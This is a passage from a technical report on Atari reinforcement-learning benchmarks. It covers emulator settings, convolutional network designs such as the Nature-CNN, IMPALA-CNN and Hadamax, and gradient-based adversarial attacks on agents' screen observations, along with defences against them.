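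Skipping twice also means that taking the maximum over two frames no longer reliably removes flicker. On ALE/Breakout-v5 the code would combine frames 12 and 16, both even, so an object drawn only on odd frames would stay invisible. This matters more for the blinking shots in Space Invaders than for Breakout. Training for 50 million decisions also takes 800 million frames at a skip of 16, compared with 200 million at a skip of 4.

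Even a full environment name can refer to different settings. Older Gym documentation lists the v5 environments with a frame skip of 5 and all 18 actions, while the current pages list a frame skip of 4 and only the actions that do something in the game. Since version 0.11, the ALE package has registered only the NoFrameskip-v4 and v5 names, so anyone repeating an experiment on Breakout-v4 has to rebuild the environment from its parameters. Other libraries use other defaults. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* gives a frame skip of 4 with sticky actions off, which matches neither registered name.

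### Lives, rewards, time limits and actions

Mnih and colleagues ended each training episode when the agent lost a life, but let test episodes run to the end of the game. Ending training episodes this way teaches the agent directly that losing a life is bad. Machado and colleagues recommend ending episodes only when the game ends, because the life counter is game-specific information and other researchers had found that ending episodes at a lost life can hurt performance. A more basic mistake is to end test episodes at the first lost life too, so that the Breakout score covers one ball instead of five.

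In Breakout, unlike Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders, the player must press fire to launch each ball. Many researchers add a "fire reset" wrapper, code that presses the button automatically, so a disturbed agent always gets its next ball. Without the wrapper, the agent may stand idle until a time limit ends the episode. The same attack on the same network can therefore produce different scores depending on whether the wrapper is used.

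Reward clipping should affect only training. If the test code also uses the clipped rewards, clearing a full Breakout wall scores 108 points instead of 432, and clearing a full wave of Space Invaders scores 36 instead of 630. Toromanoff and colleagues found that clipping also distorted play in Bowling. Agents avoided strikes and knocked the pins down one at a time to collect many small rewards instead of a single large one.

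The time limit, five minutes in Machado and colleagues' work and 30 in *Rainbow*, matters most in easy games such as Atlantis, where the agent never dies and its score is roughly proportional to the time allowed. If both the clean and the attacked agent survive until the limit, an attack can look harmless even if it would have killed the agent given more time. SABER, the benchmark that Toromanoff and colleagues propose, in effect removes the limit and cuts an episode off only after five minutes without reward. They needed some cutoff because an emulator bug sometimes left Battle Zone stuck for more than 20 hours.

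The last choice is between all 18 actions and each game's reduced set. SABER requires all 18, partly because the reduced set for some games differs between versions of the library, which had caused trouble for someone trying to reproduce a Breakout result. Toromanoff and colleagues suspect that agents find it harder to learn to press fire when they have more actions to try. In Breakout, having all 18 seems equally likely to make it easier. Nine of the 18 actions include the fire button, and any of them launches the ball, so an agent choosing at random presses fire half the time, compared with a quarter of the time with the reduced set of four.

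### How much the settings matter together

Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow with sticky actions, all 18 actions and no life information, and kept the 30-minute limit. They measured scores on a scale where random play is 0% and the human world record is 100%. Rainbow's median score fell from 4.20% in its published results to 2.61% under the new settings. This 1.59-point drop is nearly as large as the 1.8-point gap between Rainbow and DQN when both had the same settings, a gap that reflects several years of improvements to the algorithm.

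A longer time limit on its own raised the mean score of the same retrained Rainbow agents, from 14.86% at five minutes to 17.09% at 30 minutes and 24.54% with no limit. The median rose much less, from 2.35% to 2.83%, because most of the gain came from a few games in which the agent could keep playing.

This comparison does not show which of the three changed settings lowered the scores. Toromanoff and colleagues used their own implementation, trained only one agent on most games, and averaged scores from training, whereas the published Rainbow scores came from the best version of each agent. The two sets of DQN results below, for the three games, have the same problem. Their human-normalised scores are calculated from the *Nature* references.

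| | Breakout | Ms. Pac-Man | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN in *Nature*, 2015 | 401.2 | 2,311 | 1,976 |
| DQN, Machado and colleagues, 2018 | 35.1 | 3,116.2 | 823.6 |
| Human-normalised, 2015 | 1,327% | 13% | 122% |
| Human-normalised, 2018 | 111% | 18% | 45% |

In 2018, Machado and colleagues reported scores 91% lower than those of Mnih and colleagues on Breakout and 58% lower on Space Invaders, but 35% higher on Ms. Pac-Man, so no single correction factor could convert one set of results into the other. Machado and colleagues used sticky actions, all 18 actions, a frame skip of 5 and no life information. They also averaged the last 100 training episodes, while Mnih and colleagues tested the best version of the agent found during training. On Breakout, Machado and colleagues' agents averaged 75.1 after 50 million frames, 57.9 after 100 million and 35.1 after 200 million, so reporting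 the best of these averages instead of the last would have more than doubled the score.

Sticky actions are unlikely to be the main cause of the drop on Space Invaders, because DQN scored about the same with and without them after 50 million frames. Machado and colleagues did not publish a matching deterministic run for Breakout, but they name it as one of only three games, with Gopher and Pong, in which both DQN and Sarsa(λ) did worse than in earlier publications.

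### What a robustness paper has to state

The Farama Foundation asks researchers to report the sticky-action probability and the action set. A robustness paper needs to report more than these two settings, and to give training and testing values separately wherever they differ.

| Setting | What to state |
|---|---|
| Environment | Full name and package version, with game mode and difficulty if they are not the defaults |
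| Frame skip | Total emulator frames per decision, counting every wrapper |
| Randomness | Sticky-action probability, whether it applies per frame or per decision, and any no-op starts |
| Preprocessing | Maximum over frames, greyscale, image size, resizing library and stack length |
| Disturbance | Whether it enters before or after preprocessing |
| Actions | All 18 or the reduced set |
| Lives | Whether losing one ends the episode, and whether code presses fire automatically |
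| Score | Unclipped game points, and which version of the agent earned them |
| Time limit | Length in frames, and how many episodes reached it |
| Training | Emulator frames and number of network updates |

The last row needs both the number of updates and the number of frames because one can change without the other. When Toromanoff and colleagues trained one agent on ten copies of the game at once, the number of updates stayed the same but the agent had about six times as many frames to learn from. Its Space Invaders score rose from 7,385 to 24,183.

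The paper should also report the random-play score, measured under the same settings. Copying the score of 1.7 for Breakout from the *Nature* paper assumes the same action set, time limit and handling of the fire button. When an attack reduces an agent's score to a few points, a one-point error in the random-play score changes the share of its learned performance that the agent appears to have kept.

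## The Nature-CNN network and its use as a baseline

Agents trained with identical emulator settings can still use different networks to turn the screen into an action. The Nature-CNN, the usual baseline, has three convolutional layers and one hidden layer of 512 units. With PPO, it outputs action probabilities and an estimate of future reward.

### From the screen to an action

A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across an image. In the first layer, each filter covers 8 by 8 pixels in all four stacked images, or 256 numbers. The layer multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. The filter then moves four pixels along, a distance known as its stride, and repeats the calculation with the same weights. The number of positions along one side of the image is

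(input size − filter size) / stride + 1.

For the first layer this gives (84 − 8)/4 + 1 = 20, so its 32 filters produce 32 maps of 20 by 20 values. The second layer has 64 filters of 4 by 4 with a stride of 2, which gives (20 − 4)/2 + 1 = 9. The third has 64 filters of 3 by 3 with a stride of 1, which gives 7. The network then flattens the last 64 maps into one list of 7 × 7 × 64 = 3,136 values. Each of the 512 hidden units has its own weight for every value in the list.

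| Layer | Output | Parameters | Multiplications per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 filters of 8×8, stride 4 | 20×20×32 | 8,224 | 3.28 million |
| 64 filters of 4×4, stride 2 | 9×9×64 | 32,832 | 2.65 million |
| 64 filters of 3×3, stride 1 | 7×7×64 | 36,928 | 1.81 million |
| Hidden layer | 512 | 1,606,144 | 1.61 million |
| Output, four actions | 4 | 2,052 | 0.002 million |
| Total | | 1,686,180 | 9.35 million |

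The parameters in the first row are 8 × 8 × 4 × 32 weights plus one bias per filter. Breakout has four actions. Ms. Pac-Man has nine, which adds only 2,565 parameters.

The fully connected hidden layer holds 95% of the parameters but performs only 17% of the multiplications, because it uses each weight once per decision, while the convolutional filters reuse theirs at every position.

The convolutional layers combine information only over short distances. Each value in the first layer's output depends on a patch of 8 by 8 pixels. The patch grows to 8 + 3 × 4 = 20 pixels across in the second layer and to 20 + 2 × 8 = 36 in the third, which is the network's receptive field. Neighbouring values in the last maps depend on patches 8 pixels apart, and seven such patches exactly span the image, since 36 + 6 × 8 = 84. In Breakout, when the ball is among the bricks, no single patch covers both the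 ball and the paddle, so only the hidden layer can relate the two.

The overlap between patches also determines how far a change to one pixel spreads. A pixel in the corner of the image lies in only one patch, so it can affect only one of the 49 positions in the last feature maps, while a pixel near the centre can affect 25.

### How flattening ties features to screen positions

Suppose one filter in the last convolutional layer responds to the ball. Its response is the same wherever the ball appears, because the filter uses the same weights everywhere. After flattening, however, the hidden layer has a separate weight for each of the 64 filters at each of the 49 positions, so it multiplies the response to a ball on the left by different weights from the response to a ball on the right. The agent has to learn what to do in each case from experience of that case.

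If the whole picture moves 8 pixels to the right, nearly every response moves one cell over and is multiplied by weights that training adjusted for a different position. The hidden units may then receive a pattern that is new to them, even though the picture contains the same objects in the same arrangement.

This design suits Atari games because the agent needs to know exactly where things are, and parts of the screen stay fixed. The paddle in Breakout stays on one row, and the maze in Ms. Pac-Man never moves within a level. Averaging each feature map into a single number would indicate that there is a ball somewhere but lose most of the information about its position. However, the agent's skill depends on the layout it trained on, so it may play worse when the layout changes.

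### Reasons to use it as a baseline

The Nature-CNN needs little memory or compute. Its parameters take up less than 7 megabytes at four bytes each, and one decision needs fewer than 10 million multiplications. Using it instead of a larger network saves even more compute under iterative attacks, which run the network many times per decision.

The Nature-CNN is also a known reference. Kooi and colleagues list Double DQN, Dueling DQN, Noisy DQN, C51 and Rainbow among the later agents that used it. They attribute its continued use to its general effectiveness and the difficulty of making larger networks work in reinforcement learning. If the emulator settings match, researchers can compare their Nature-CNN agent's clean score with a decade of published scores to see if something has gone wrong.

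The best scientific reason to use the Nature-CNN for both the baseline and the defended agent is that it isolates the effect of the defence. If two agents share the same network, algorithm, settings and training budget, and only one has the defence, then any difference in their scores under attack that is larger than the variation between training runs comes from the defence. If only the defended agent used a new network, the comparison would mix the effects of the network and the defence.

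Testing a defence on the Nature-CNN alone shows whether it helps that network, but a stronger network may not have the weakness that the defence repairs. Suppose that a defence raises the share of learned play that a Nature-CNN agent keeps under attack from 10% to 30%. A stronger network might keep 28% without the defence and 30% with it, which would make the defence nearly useless there. It might instead go from 28% to 48%, in which case the defence adds something that a better network does not provide. Telling these cases apart requires testing both networks with and without the defence, which takes four agents per game and several training runs of each.

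Results from undisturbed play suggest that improvements often depend on the network and algorithm they are used with. In *Impoola*, Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) tried gradually removing small weights and resetting inactive units, two methods that other researchers had developed mainly for agents that learn Q values. Neither improved the scores of their PPO agents. A defence could also fail to carry over to another network or algorithm, though clean scores do not show that it will.

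### One label for several networks

A baseline is a known reference only if everyone uses its name for the same network. Bykovets, Metz and colleagues (2022), in *BARReL*, use the name "Nature-CNN" for a baseline with three convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and 2,246,416 parameters, a third more than the 1,686,180 in the table above.

The description fits the 2015 design, which also has two fully connected layers if the output layer is counted, but the parameter count doesn't. The output PPO uses to estimate future reward adds only 513 parameters. A second hidden layer of 512 units would add another 262,656, for a total of about 1.95 million, still almost 300,000 short of the reported count. Bykovets and colleagues also give a single count for games with four, six and nine actions, although the size of the output layer depends on the number of actions.

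The discrepancy doesn't undermine their comparison between networks, because the version with their attention module has only 1,993 more parameters. But it means nobody can rebuild the baseline from its name alone, and its scores are not strictly comparable with those of other Nature-CNN agents.

Other papers keep the convolutional layers and change what follows. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) calls his network the Nature-DQN architecture, but it has two hidden layers of 64 units instead of one with 512. With four actions and PPO's two outputs, it has about 283,000 parameters, a sixth of the original number. The PQN network in the Hadamax study keeps the original layer sizes but normalises the values in each layer. A robustness paper can make clear which network it used by listing the input size, layers and parameter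 count for each game.

### IMPALA-CNN

The most common replacement is the IMPALA-CNN, named after a 2018 training algorithm. Trumpp and colleagues describe it as having 15 convolutional layers in three blocks. Each block starts with a layer of 3-by-3 filters, followed by max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood and here halves the width and height. Four more convolutional layers follow in two pairs, each with a residual connection that adds the pair's input to its output. Each layer has 16 filters in the first block and 32 in the other two. The network then flattens the result and passes it to 256 hidden units.

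For an Atari input of 84 by 84 by 4, the last feature maps are 11 by 11, and flattening them produces 3,872 values. The network has fewer parameters than the Nature-CNN (about 1.09 million with four actions) but needs nearly six times as many multiplications per decision (about 54 million). Its fully connected layer still holds 91% of the parameters, so like the Nature-CNN, it ties features to screen positions.

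Trumpp and colleagues state that the IMPALA-CNN substantially outperforms the Nature-CNN, citing earlier Atari results as part of their evidence. It also tends to lose less of its score on altered Atari games, as a later section describes. But Kooi and colleagues trained PQN with an IMPALA-type network on 57 games, and in their table of final scores it did worse than the usual PQN network on 39 games, better on 16 and the same on two.

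The hyperparameters may explain part of this. Kooi and colleagues used those of the original PQN for every network. Trumpp and colleagues tried five learning rates and warn that choosing the right one is crucial when comparing networks of different sizes. A paper that adds the IMPALA-CNN as its stronger network therefore has to show that this network raises the clean score with the algorithm the paper uses.

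### Hadamax

Kooi and colleagues kept the Nature-CNN's depth of three convolutional layers but changed how those layers shrink the image. The Nature-CNN does so by moving its filters in large steps. Their Hadamax encoder moves its filters one pixel at a time and shrinks the image with max-pooling, which also makes the output slightly less sensitive to small shifts.

Each layer also has two sets of filters that process the same input in parallel. The network multiplies their outputs value by value (the Hadamard product), so a result is large only if both sets respond. The third change replaces the rule that sets negative values to zero with GELU, a smoother function that lets small negative values through.

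In training runs of 200 million frames on 57 games, with five seeds, PQN's median human-normalised score was 80% higher with the Hadamax encoder than without it. PQN with Hadamax reached Rainbow's published score after about 90 million frames, whereas the original PQN had needed about 260 million. Scores improved by over 100% on more than 17 games and fell by more than half on only one.

The final scores on this report's three games show smaller gains.

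| Encoder with PQN | Breakout | Ms. Pac-Man | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature-type | 489.6 | 4,909.7 | 15,125.0 |
| IMPALA-type | 470.3 | 4,584.7 | 13,800.3 |
| Hadamax | 607.4 | 6,968.3 | 22,258.0 |
| Hadamax against Nature-type | +24% | +42% | +47% |

The IMPALA-type network scores 4% to 9% lower than the Nature-type network on these games. With five seeds and no measure of spread in the table, differences of that size could be due to chance. The gains from Hadamax are large enough to matter for a robustness test, because an agent that scores 47% more in Space Invaders survives longer and reaches situations that the weaker agent rarely meets.

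To find out which changes mattered, Kooi and colleagues removed them one at a time and retrained on all 57 games for 40 million frames. Removing max-pooling hurt performance the most and removing GELU the least. They also added each change on its own to the ordinary PQN network, and concluded from both experiments that the combination was key, which shows that a component's value can depend on the rest of the network.

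The gain also varied with the algorithm. Hadamax improved C51 by about 70% on a subset of ten games. On a subset of three games, it improved Rainbow by 30% and DQN by 20%. Deepening the encoder to five or seven convolutional layers did not help.

The comparison between encoders doesn't fully isolate the effect of the design, because Hadamax is also bigger. With an input of 84 by 84 pixels, the encoder in the published code produces final feature maps of 11 by 11, which flatten to 7,744 values, compared with 3,136 in the Nature-CNN. The whole network has about 4.1 million parameters, more than twice as many as the Nature-CNN. Kooi and colleagues did not test a Nature-CNN of the same size, so some of the gain may come from the larger hidden layer.

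By the arithmetic used above, Hadamax needs about 157 million multiplications per decision, 17 times as many as the Nature-CNN, but the extra training time was modest. On an A100, a graphics card for data centres, 40 million frames of training took about 45 minutes with Hadamax and about 20 with the Nature-CNN. At those rates, five full training runs on each of three games take about 56 hours instead of 25. Training time is therefore a weak reason to leave out a second network, at least with an algorithm as fast as PQN. Adversarial training would increase the training time for both networks.

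### Impoola

Trumpp and colleagues came to their design by accident. They meant to remove weights throughout an IMPALA-CNN, but a programming mistake removed them only from the fully connected layer after flattening. The agent still played well with only a tiny fraction of that layer's weights left.

They then replaced flattening with global average pooling, which reduces each of the final feature maps to its mean. In a version with twice the usual number of filters and an input of 64 by 64 pixels, this cut the number of parameters from 1,441,680 to 409,488, and the fully connected layer's share of them from 73% to 4%.

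They tested the result, Impoola-CNN, on Procgen, a set of 16 games with program-generated levels, which lets researchers train an agent on some levels and test it on others. They trained PPO agents on 200 levels per game for 25 million steps, with five runs per game, and tested them on the full range of levels. They combined the scores using the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results. The largest Impoola-CNN scored 17% higher than the largest IMPALA-CNN and had 35% fewer parameters.

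A further experiment tested sensitivity to position directly in Bigfish, a Procgen game. It shifted all the fish together by up to 8 pixels in each direction against a fixed background and added up the changes in the agent's action probabilities. The IMPALA-CNN's probabilities changed substantially and the Impoola-CNN's much less. The right action depends mostly on where the fish are relative to each other, which the shifts didn't change, so this result supports the argument that flattening makes an agent sensitive to absolute position.

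Lower sensitivity does not always improve performance. In Coinrun and Ninja, where the view follows the player's character, the IMPALA-CNN did better than the less sensitive Impoola-CNN, especially early in training. The Impoola-CNN overtook it in the harder versions of these games.

Trumpp and colleagues did not test average pooling on Atari, where its effect is hard to predict. Networks can use a border of zeros around the input to work out absolute positions, but the Nature-CNN adds no such border, so average pooling would probably lose more information about position there than it does in Impoola. Ignoring shifts would not make a Breakout agent robust if the agent could no longer tell where the ball is.

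### PlayTrain

Comparing results from different papers mixes the effect of the network with that of the training algorithm. In *PlayTrain*, Truong, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested the Nature-CNN and IMPALA-CNN networks, each with both the PPO and IMPALA algorithms, on 24 games that a large language model wrote in JavaScript as imitations of existing ones. Eight imitate Atari games, including Breakout and Space Invaders but not Ms. Pac-Man.

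The clearest numbers concern speed. On one machine with four H100 graphics cards, the average number of agent steps per second was as follows.

| Algorithm | Nature-CNN | IMPALA-CNN | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 1,070,000 | 350,000 | 3.1 |
| PPO | 185,000 | 68,000 | 2.7 |

The smaller network trains about three times as fast with either algorithm. Even the slowest combination of network and algorithm would take about 12 minutes to make 50 million decisions, the number in a standard Atari run. These speeds depend on the JavaScript games, which run far faster than the Atari emulator.

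Truong and colleagues compare the two networks only through learning curves, from three seeds and 100 million steps per game. Their table of final scores covers only the IMPALA-CNN. The choice of algorithm can also make a large difference. In the imitation of Freeway, the IMPALA algorithm scored zero with both networks and every seed, while PPO scored 12 to 13 in five of its six runs.

The study provides little evidence about which network is better for Atari. Each observation is a single colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, so an agent without memory cannot infer which way the Breakout ball is moving. Truong and colleagues did not tune settings for any game, and they trained IMPALA with clipped rewards and a discount factor of 0.99, but PPO with unclipped rewards and a discount factor of 0.999. Some of the games also offer little basis for comparison. In the Space Invaders imitation, agents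 with the IMPALA-CNN averaged 395 and 392 points, only slightly above the 340 for random play.

### Random filters that never learn

Norton, by contrast, set the convolutional filters to random values, froze them, and let PPO train only the layers after them. The filters turn the screen into 3,136 values in an arbitrary way that training doesn't improve. If such an agent plays well, the later layers can learn to play from features that nobody designed or trained for the game.

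In Breakout without sticky actions, three frozen agents scored 221, 351 and 303. An agent with learned filters scored 388 under the same conditions, so the best frozen agent reached 90% of that score. Norton then tested the same agents with sticky actions at a probability of 0.25, averaging scores over 100 episodes per agent and condition.

| Breakout agent | Sticky actions in training | Score without sticky actions | Score with sticky actions |
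|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, seed 5 | No | 221 | 130 |
| Frozen, seed 10 | No | 351 | 26 |
| Frozen, seed 0 | No | 303 | 26 |
| Frozen, three further runs | Introduced gradually | – | 49, 63 and 53 |
| Learned filters, one run | Yes | 388 | 298 |

Two of the frozen agents lost more than 90% of their score, although the picture they received was as clear as before. The third lost 41%. The agent with learned filters lost 23%, but it had trained with sticky actions and the frozen agents had not, so their larger losses don't show that random filters are fragile.

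The fairer comparison is between agents that were all trained with sticky actions. Frozen agents learned almost nothing when the sticky-action probability was 0.25 from the start. When Norton raised it gradually as the agent improved, they averaged 55, less than a fifth of the 298 with learned filters. Learned filters therefore seem to matter much more when the agent has to react to events it cannot predict.

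That conclusion rests on only one agent with learned filters and three gradually trained frozen agents that all derive from the seed-10 setup. The two kinds of agent also came from different PPO implementations, and frozen agents failed to learn Breakout in the one that produced the learned filters. Norton's hidden layers have 64 units, so a frozen network with the usual 512 might do better or worse.

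Success with random filters also varies from one set to another. In one series of Pong experiments, agents learned with about a quarter of the sets. When Norton changed how the output layer was initialized, about a quarter of the sets worked again, but none were the same as before. Learned filters did not guarantee success either, as only 2 of the 14 Pong agents that used them in one implementation reached expert level.

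Norton also counted the active units in the first hidden layer, defined as those with an average output above 0.01. In Breakout, frozen agents had 17 to 26 active units out of 64, and agents with learned filters had 51 to 59. In Space Invaders, two frozen agents had 42 each, compared with 61 with learned filters. Switching off the active units in frozen Breakout agents reduced the score to about 2, close to random play. Under sticky actions, almost the same number of units stayed active even as the score collapsed. Norton concludes that the policy failed under sticky actions even though the features it used remained intact.

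In deterministic Breakout, an agent can score over 300 with filters that have learned nothing, so a high clean score is poor evidence that a change to the convolutional layers has improved the agent's vision. A collapse under disturbance is also ambiguous if the agent trained in a deterministic game, because its policy may fail as soon as play differs from what it saw in training, however good its filters are. Testing the same agent with sticky actions and an undisturbed picture helps to show whether the filters or the policy caused the collapse, and it requires no further training.

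## Attacks and noise on what the agent sees

An attack on observations changes the picture that reaches the agent but not the game itself. Changes of less than one grey level per pixel can remove most of an ordinary agent's score. Defended agents lose less of their score, but how much less depends on the attack and the game.

### The threat and its units

Let s be the stack of images that correctly shows the game. The attacker adds a change η, the agent chooses its action from s + η, and the emulator carries out that action in the unaltered game. In most papers the attacker may change every pixel at every decision, as long as no pixel moves by more than the perturbation budget:

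|ηᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

The attacker usually also has full access to the network and its weights. This is called a white-box attack, and an attack without that access is called a black-box attack.

A grey image stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and researchers usually divide these numbers by 255 before passing them to the network. One grey level is then 1/255, or about 0.0039, and a budget of ε = 0.01 is 2.55 grey levels.

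A budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of a grey level. An ordinary image file stores only whole grey levels, so rounding would undo a change that small if the attacker altered the stored image. The attacker can therefore apply it only to the decimal numbers inside the program, after the pixel values are divided by 255.

### Gradient attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which came from research on image classifiers, needs only one gradient computation per decision. Let a* be the action the network prefers on the clean image, and let J(s, a*) = −log π(a*|s), a loss that grows as the network gives a* less probability. The attack is

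η = ε · sign(∇ₛ J(s, a*)).

The gradient shows whether brightening a given pixel would raise or lower the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of this effect, so every pixel moves by the full ε in whichever way makes a* less likely.

The many tiny changes in an attack add up because they all push the network's preference for an action the same way. If that preference were a simple weighted sum of n pixels, all with weights of size w, an attack that changed each pixel by ε would shift it by ε·n·w. If each pixel moved up or down at random instead, most of the changes would cancel, and the typical shift would be ε·√n·w. An Atari agent receives 28,224 pixel values, whose square root is 168, so the attack would have 168 times the effect of random noise of the same size. Real networks are only roughly linear over small changes, so the actual ratio differs.

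Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. It starts from s₀ = s and repeats

sₖ₊₁ = clip(sₖ + α · sign(∇ₛ J(sₖ, a*)), s − ε, s + ε),

where α is the step size and "clip" returns any pixel that has left its permitted range to the nearest edge. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, used 30 steps of ε/10 against defended agents. These steps add up to 3ε, so a pixel that first moves the wrong way can still cross its whole range, which is 2ε wide.

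An attacker can also use either method to force a particular action b. Instead of raising J(s, a*), the attacker lowers J(s, b), which makes b more likely.

### When a changed action costs points

If an attack changes one action from a* to b and the agent plays normally afterwards, the expected loss is Q(s, a*) − Q(s, b). This loss is often close to zero, for example while the ball in Breakout is travelling upwards. Sun and colleagues point out that DQN's training makes its Q values accurate but does not keep them far apart. A tiny change to the image can therefore reverse the order of two actions with nearly equal Q values, but swapping them reduces the agent's expected return only slightly.

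The share of decisions that an attack changes is a poor measure of how much the score drops. In Breakout, an attack could change half of an agent's actions and barely lower the score, or change one action just before the ball comes down and make the agent lose a ball.

An attacker that plans ahead can do more damage than one that forces the action with the lowest Q value at each decision, because the agent's Q values assume that nobody will disturb it later. Suppose Ms. Pac-Man reaches a junction where turning left would mean 50 fewer points. Turning right would lose nothing in normal play, but it leads into a corridor where one more wrong move would lose a life. An attacker that ranks actions by their Q values sends her left, while one that plans ahead sends her right and attacks again in the corridor. Sun and colleagues call attacks that treat each decision separately "myopic", and prove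 that four types of them can miss the most damaging attack.

### The first demonstration

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) say they were the first to study such attacks on trained reinforcement learning agents. They trained Nature-CNN agents on Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders, using DQN and two algorithms that learn action probabilities directly, A3C and TRPO. For each game and algorithm, they trained five agents and kept up to three whose scores came within 80% of the best. Each result is an average over ten episodes.

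DQN always takes the action with the highest Q value. A very small change to the image usually doesn't change which action that is, so the gradient of the choice is zero almost everywhere. An experimenter who applied the FGSM formula directly would get no perturbation and might conclude that DQN was immune. Huang and colleagues avoided this by converting the Q values into probabilities when they computed the attack.

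FGSM substantially lowered scores in every game and with every algorithm tested. In many cases, ε = 0.001 was enough to cut the score by at least half. DQN agents were more vulnerable than the others, especially on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

They also tried a different limit, which capped the total change to the image but let single pixels change a lot. For the same ε, attacks under this limit did the most damage. In one Pong example, the best attack drew a fake ball below the real one. A person would notice the fake ball, whereas the changes at ε = 0.001 disappear when the image is converted back to whole grey levels.

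In a black-box test, attacks computed on one agent were applied to another. The attacks weakened somewhat when the two agents came from separate training runs of the same algorithm, and more when the agents came from different algorithms. In most games they still lowered the score significantly, especially at larger budgets. Keeping a network's weights secret is therefore weak protection if an attacker can train a similar agent.

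The general finding is well supported because it appeared in all four games. The results for Space Invaders by itself are less precise, because Huang and colleagues present them as curves and ten episodes are few for a game whose scores vary so much.

### An attacker that learns

An attacker can also learn by trial and error which changes do the most damage over a whole episode. An earlier method, SA-RL, trains a second agent to do this and rewards it for the points the victim loses. In theory this agent can find the strongest attack, but on Atari it has to choose 28,224 pixel changes at every decision, which is too many to learn well.

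Sun and colleagues' attack, PA-AD, has two parts. The "director" is a learning agent that decides how to change the victim's behaviour. If the victim always takes its preferred action, the director picks the action it should take instead. The director therefore has about as many options as the game has actions, which is four in Breakout. The "actor", which does no learning, then uses gradients to find the image change within the budget that pushes the victim furthest towards the chosen action. The method needs white-box access to the victim, and its theoretical guarantee holds only if the director's training finds the best policy, which can't be ensured.

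They tested it on Breakout against an A2C agent with the Nature-CNN. The perturbation budget was ε = 0.0005, about an eighth of a grey level, and each score is an average over 1,000 episodes. The last column subtracts 1.7, the random-play score given in the *Nature* paper.

| Attack | What it does at each decision | Mean score | Learned play retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 356 | 100% |
| Random | Moves each pixel up or down by ε at random | 355 | 100% |
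| SA-RL | Applies pixel changes chosen by a learned attacker | 353 | 99% |
| MaxDiff | Changes the action probabilities as much as possible | 304 | 85% |
| MinBest | Makes the preferred action less likely, with FGSM | 86 | 24% |
| MinBest with momentum | The same, in ten steps | 74 | 20% |
| PA-AD | Pushes the agent as the director chooses | 44 | 12% |

At the same budget, this agent keeps 85% of its learned play under MaxDiff but only 12% under PA-AD, so a paper that tested it only with MaxDiff could overstate its robustness. The SA-RL result calls for particular caution, because the attack is optimal in theory but had almost no effect after the same amount of training.

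PA-AD was also the strongest attack in the other 12 combinations of game and algorithm that Sun and colleagues tested on undefended agents. On Pong, with ε = 0.0002, it lowered a DQN agent's score from 21, the highest possible, to −21, the lowest. The director needed 10 million frames of training against the A2C agents, as many as the agents had received.

In 11 of the 13 combinations, the budget was less than half a grey level. If the clean images contain only whole-number grey levels, rounding the attacked images would remove these perturbations. The results still show how sensitive the networks are, but an attacker who could alter only the screen would need a larger budget.

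### Training agents to resist

Adversarial training, in which the agent learns from attacked images, is the most direct defence. It tends to help most against attacks similar to those used in training, and it can lower the agent's score when there is no attack.

Zhang and colleagues took a more formal approach in 2020. They describe the problem as a game with an added adversary, a function that replaces each state s with some image from the permitted set B(s) before the agent acts. Against a fixed agent, finding the worst adversary is itself a reinforcement learning problem, and SA-RL later used this result. Their defence, SA-DQN, adds a penalty to DQN's ordinary training loss. In the notation of Sun and colleagues, the penalty for a state s is

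max{ max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c },

where c is a small constant. The inner part searches the permitted images for the one on which some other action does best compared with a*. Suppose that left is worth 5.0 and right 4.6 on the clean image, but on the worst permitted image left is worth 4.7 and right 4.9. The penalty is then 0.2. Training lowers it until left leads by at least c on every permitted image, after which the penalty stays at −c and no longer affects the weights. Searching every permitted image exactly would take too long, so Zhang and colleagues compute an upper limit on the worst case instead.

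Oikarinen and colleagues introduced RADIAL, also in 2020. It adds a similar loss but uses interval bounds to calculate the worst case. Each pixel enters the network as a range from its value minus ε to its value plus ε, and each layer calculates new ranges from the ones it receives. For example, a unit with weights of 0.5 and −0.3 and inputs of 0.4 and 0.6 has a clean output of 0.02. With ε = 0.01, its range extends 0.01 × (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.008 either side, from 0.012 to 0.028. If the preferred action's lower bound in the last layer exceeds every other action's upper bound, no change of up to ε per pixel can alter the choice. The ranges are often wider than necessary because the calculation assumes that all units can reach their extremes at once.

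Sun and colleagues compared several defences for A2C on Bank Heist, a game about driving through mazes and robbing banks. SA-A2C is Zhang and colleagues' defence applied to A2C. PA-ATLA alternates between training the agent and training a PA-AD attacker against it. Each score is an average over 50 episodes.

| Training | Clean | MinBest, 3 grey levels | PA-AD, 1 grey level | PA-AD, 3 grey levels |
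|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary A2C | 1,228 | 697 | 436 | 284 |
| Adversarial, with MinBest | 948 | 813 | 704 | 521 |
| Adversarial, with MaxDiff | 743 | 638 | 529 | 403 |
| SA-A2C | 1,029 | 786 | 836 | 644 |
| PA-ATLA | 1,076 | 842 | 862 | 757 |

Every defence raised the score under PA-AD but lowered the clean score by between 12% and 39%. Training with MinBest protected the agent well against MinBest, but PA-AD at three grey levels still reduced its score to 45% below its clean score. PA-ATLA did best in all the attacked columns, though two of these use the attack it trained against. Its lead over SA-A2C at one grey level is small and could be due to chance.

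Averaging scores over attacks would have hidden the benefit of adversarial training. Across the five disturbances that Sun and colleagues tried at three grey levels, the ordinary agent averaged 777 and the agent trained with MinBest averaged 774. Under PA-AD, the most damaging of the five, they scored 284 and 521. The lowest score shows how an agent fares against a capable attacker, who would choose the attack that produces it.

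### Why a defence has to face an adaptive attack

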